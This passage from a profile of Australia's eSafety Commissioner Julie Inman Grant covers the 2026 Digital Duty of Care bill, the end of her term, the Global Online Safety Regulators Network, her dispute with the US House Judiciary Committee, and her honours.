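Most of the Commissioner's powers apply to a particular piece of material or to a rule in a code. The Digital Duty of Care bill gives companies a general duty to look for and reduce risks before anyone complains, which is close to making Safety by Design compulsory. An independent review of the Online Safety Act had recommended this duty, and the Australian Government committed to it in *Govt response to the independent review Online Safety Act 2021*, on the grounds that companies are best placed to manage the risks of their own services.

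Companies will have to assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new risks, according to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. They must give people under 18 stronger protection from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders. Users will be able to turn off algorithmic feeds and will have to prove their age to see pornography. The rules also cover AI chatbots.

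Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap told a Senate inquiry that the bill could lead to widespread censorship. Companies risk large fines for leaving up harmful content but usually lose nothing by deleting harmless content, so deleting is safer. One of Google's senior executives also warned that teenagers and children might lose access to Gmail because of the requirement to check ages. Free speech groups objected that the regulator would have too much power to decide what counts as harmful.

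Inman Grant responded to the companies on 10 November 2026, telling the inquiry that she had seen no sign of companies over-censoring, particularly in the past two years (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). She argued that companies try to show users as much as possible because they earn money from engagement, and that most excessive removals come from automated moderation without human checks. She was open to a narrower definition of harmful content, which she said would make the law easier for her office to enforce.

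Her point about incentives is sound but limited, because her evidence came from a period when the fines were much lower. The bill then proposed a maximum of A$109 million, and a company facing that might well rely more on automated moderation, which she blamed for excessive removals. The bill has some safeguards. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's inquiry report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has sections on excluded material, including public health, public interest and religious material. The protection those exclusions give will depend on how cautiously companies interpret them.

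The government had already made one concession in October, when it revised the bill to reduce the minister's own powers, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). It lacked a Senate majority until it reached a deal with the Greens on 24 November, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). The Greens' amendments strengthened the companies' objection by raising the maximum penalty to 5 percent of a company's global revenue.

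Parliament passed the bill the next day, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

### The end of her term

Inman Grant will probably not enforce most of it. Under the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), one schedule would start the day after the bill becomes law by royal assent, and two others a year later. Her appointment runs from 16 January 2022 to 15 January 2027, according to *eSafety Commissioner*, an entry in the government's official directory that lists no successor.

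The end of her term alone does not prove she is leaving, but early in 2026 she said she might step down the next year, according to thereport.live's *Australia’s online safety chief defends under-16 social media ban*. By October, McConvey was describing her as the outgoing commissioner and reporting that Australia could turn eSafety into a committee to enforce the duty of care. The Senate committee's November outline of the bill's main provisions has no heading for such a change, so the change may need separate legislation.

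There is a good case for having several commissioners instead of one. The Commissioner has to decide personally whether an insult is abuse or a video should be blocked, and now has a general duty to enforce against some of the world's richest companies. Several members could check one another's judgment on a case like Elston's. They would also share the hostility. Inman Grant received death threats during the dispute with X, and a job that brings threats on one named person will be harder to fill. But decisions would be slower, which matters when a video of an attack is spreading by the hour.

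## What is her standing outside Australia?

Inman Grant has no authority over other countries' regulators, and a Federal Court judge doubted that she could order a company to hide posts from people abroad. Her influence overseas comes from running the oldest office of its kind, from a network of regulators she helped found, and from other governments' interest in Australia's age limit. Her prominence has also brought her into conflict with a committee of the US Congress.

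### The Global Online Safety Regulators Network

The regulators of Australia, Britain and Fiji launched the Global Online Safety Regulators Network (GOSRN) in November 2022 at a Family Online Safety Institute conference in Washington. The Broadcasting Authority of Ireland was only an observer, because it did not yet regulate online safety, but its successor, Coimisiún na Meán, later became a full member. Hendrix (2024), in *Global Online Safety Regulators Network Issues Three-Year Strategic Plan*, counts the Irish authority among four founding members.

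In the launch announcement, Ofcom's *Regulators collaborate through new global network to counter online harm*, Inman Grant said that her office had been the world's only online safety regulator in 2015. She hoped the network would prevent a "global splinternet", in which companies face different rules in every country.

Her office chaired the Global Online Safety Regulators Network when members met in London in September 2023, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Online safety regulators stand shoulder to shoulder as global network expands*. By then regulators from South Korea and South Africa had joined. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, chaired the network in 2024 and 2025, and Ireland's Niamh Hodnett took over for 2026. British, Slovak and Dutch regulators sit with Hodnett on a new leadership council, according to the network's *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026). Australia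 has no seat on the council, so eSafety is now an ordinary member. The rules limit any chair to two years in a row, so this is not much of a demotion.

The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Terms of Reference* (2024) requires each member to be a national body with legal powers or duties in online safety, independent of companies and politicians, and bound by commitments to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The independence test allows for different levels of government control, which suits eSafety because the Australian minister can give the Commissioner general directions.

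Members normally decide by consensus. If a critical matter has to go to a vote, each country has one vote and a two-thirds majority decides. A member that neglects its commitments can lose its vote and, after six months, its membership. The network cannot investigate companies, fine them or order them to remove anything, so a company that ignores one of its statements risks a penalty only if it has also broken some country's law.

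In May 2024 the network raised the prospect of working together on investigations and enforcement where non-compliance is systemic, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Global Online Safety Regulators Network publishes second position statement*. But Hendrix found nothing specific about joint enforcement in the strategic plan for 2025 to 2027. He noted, however, that the nine member countries had a combined population close to that of the United States. Brazil's data protection authority joined in July 2026 as the first South American member, as Gullino (2026) reported in *A entrada do Brasil na rede global de reguladores de segurança*. Brazil has more than 200 million people, which takes the total well past the US population. With a market that size, the members could put real pressure on a company if they all asked for the same thing.

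So far they have mostly produced shared information and principles. The most practical product is an index comparing members' laws, which helps a company see where one safety system would satisfy several countries. They also have working groups on supervising platforms and assessing risks, and have issued position statements on human rights, consistent regulation and age assurance (the methods a service uses to establish someone's age). The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Position Statement Age Assurance and Online Safety Regulation* (2026) acknowledges that some services have not complied with new age-check rules and that users have tried to get around them, both of which have happened in Australia.

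In 2025 the Global Online Safety Regulators Network also held sessions on deepfakes, intimate images shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material. These subjects are easier to agree on than a minimum age for social media, because few governments would defend such material.

### Other international posts

Inman Grant has also held posts in two groups that work to protect children online. A World Economic Forum profile written after her reappointment in January 2022 describes her as a board member of the WeProtect Global Alliance and chair of the Child Dignity Alliance's Technical Working Group. WeProtect's profile of her lists the working group but not the board seat, though it may be older, since it mentions nothing later than 2020. Neither profile is recent enough to show that she still holds these posts, and neither describes anything the working group produced under her. WeProtect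 still has a formal link with her office because it is an observer in the regulators' network.

Her work with the World Economic Forum has a clearer product, a typology of online harms published by the Forum's Global Coalition for Digital Safety. It provides common definitions for problems such as cyberbullying, hate speech and doxing (publishing someone's private details). Her contributor page at the Forum carries articles promoting it. Shared definitions can help regulators and companies avoid misunderstandings, but they do not oblige anyone to act.

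She also represents Australia in dealings with other governments. Her office, Ofcom and the European Commission's digital policy department said in a joint statement that platforms can and should do more to protect children (eSafety Commissioner, *eSafety joins forces with the European Commission’s DG CNECT*). In December 2025, eleven governments signed a call by the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse (2025) for urgent action on image-based abuse. The list of signatories names eSafety beside Australia and names no agency for any other country, so on this subject at least, the regulator speaks for the Australian government.

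### Do other countries follow Australia?

Inman Grant told the Senate committee in February 2026 that France, Spain, Malaysia and Ireland "have followed our lead" in pursuing minimum ages for social media. Supporters make a similar claim about online safety regulators in general.

Australia had the first dedicated regulator, but other countries were soon working on their own laws. When the network began in 2022, Fiji had had an Online Safety Act for four years, the European Union had its Digital Services Act, and Britain and Ireland had bills in progress. Ofcom also listed reform work in Canada, New Zealand and Singapore. Few of these countries copied Australia's institution. Fiji's Online Safety Commission resembles eSafety, but Britain, France and Ireland gave the job to media regulators. Australia has also borrowed ideas. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposed duties of care on platforms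 two years before Australia's age limit took effect and three years before Australia's Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care.

The claim about age limits is stronger, though less so for France. In 2023 the French parliament passed a law requiring parental consent for under-15s to use social media. It never took effect, but it passed more than a year before Australia's law, so the French did not get the idea from Australia. Australia may still have encouraged them to try again.

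The clearest official acknowledgement comes from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In her State of the Union address in September 2025, she said that Australia was pioneering a restriction on social media and that she was watching it closely. She also announced a panel of experts to advise on what Europe should do.

The panel reported in July 2026, and its approach differs from Australia's. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), more than 140 organisations and experts welcomed the report. They said the panel wanted any age restriction to be proportionate and to respect children's rights under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They said it also wanted providers to prove that their services are safe and suitable for everyone under 18, including AI systems, video games and video-sharing platforms as well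 as social media. Von der Leyen has promised legislation in response. So Australia influenced the European debate, but the panel's emphasis on providers is closer to Safety by Design, which Inman Grant had promoted for years, than to the age limit, which her office at first had doubts about.

Her reputation has grown with the policy's. Time magazine put her on its 2026 Health 100 list and credited her with most of the "heavy lifting" on the detail of Australia's rules, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands*. Time also argued that she had shown such limits were legally and logistically possible, and that this was leading parents elsewhere to demand them. This was generous, because by then Australia had shown that a government could make platforms restrict millions of accounts, but not that it could keep most children off social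 media.

Inman Grant rejects some of this credit. "I'm not the creator, obviously not," she said of Australia's online safety laws, describing her role as interpreting and carrying out what Parliament passes. That is correct, but the age limit still left her a good deal to decide. Less than two weeks after Parliament passed it, she told a panel in Washington that she had become "an anxious regulator", Hendrix reported. She said everything in the law was so vague that she and her minister would have to work out how to apply it.

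### The US House Judiciary Committee

Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Inman Grant on 18 November 2025, three weeks before the age limit took effect, and asked her to testify before the committee. Jordan, an ally of President Trump, gave her until 2 December.

He argued that her enforcement of the Online Safety Act imposed obligations on American companies and threatened the speech of American citizens, according to the BBC's *US congress calls Australia's internet regulator to testify*. He called her a "noted zealot for global takedowns" and cited her attempt to make X hide the church stabbing footage worldwide. If Australia could order that, he wrote, other governments might do the same.

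Jordan also accused her of colluding with "pro-censorship entities" in the United States, citing her appearance that year on a Stanford University panel with other foreign officials (Kaye, 2025, *US Congress seeks testimony from Australia’s internet regulator*). He said Stanford had tried to censor lawful American speech. Even if that is true, speaking at the university is weak evidence of collusion.

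Her office replied that she enforces Australian law and answers to Australia's communications minister and Parliament. A spokesperson said nothing the office was doing prevented American companies from showing Americans whatever they wanted. Inman Grant rejected the "zealot" label and said she would write to Jordan "explaining a few things", according to SBS's *eSafety commissioner hits back at US politician's 'zealot for global takedowns' claim*.

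The spokesperson had to answer in the present tense because the temporary order against X had also covered American users for a few weeks in 2024. Jordan therefore had a real example, but the case had ended almost eighteen months before he wrote, and an Australian court had already dealt with the threat he described.

Inman Grant is a citizen of both Australia and the United States, which makes the request harder for her to ignore. A foreign official with no ties to the United States could decline and stay away, but she faced the possibility that the committee would seek to hold her in contempt. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that she had said she worried she could face charges or worse. She called it "very unprecedented" for another country's legislature to try to compel testimony from an official doing the job her government had given her.

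By then the Australian government as a whole was handling the matter, and senior legal officials were involved, including the secretary of the Attorney-General's Department. The dispute was still unresolved, and she still faced the threat of contempt. Jordan's main stated complaint was about speech and removal orders that reach beyond Australia, though Biometric Update presented the dispute as a fight over the under-16s rule, and the timing of the letter suggests that reading.

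### Honours

Australia gave Inman Grant the Public Service Medal in January 2026, two months after Jordan's letter, for "outstanding public service to the improvement of online safety for Australians". In 2020 the World Economic Forum and Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, named her in the Agile50, their list of the people most influential in changing how government works. The Australian Financial Review has listed her among the country's most influential women, and the Sydney Morning Herald has called her a leading Australian in foreign affairs. The medal is the only state honour among these, and the rest are media and industry rankings, which are better evidence of her visibility than of her results.
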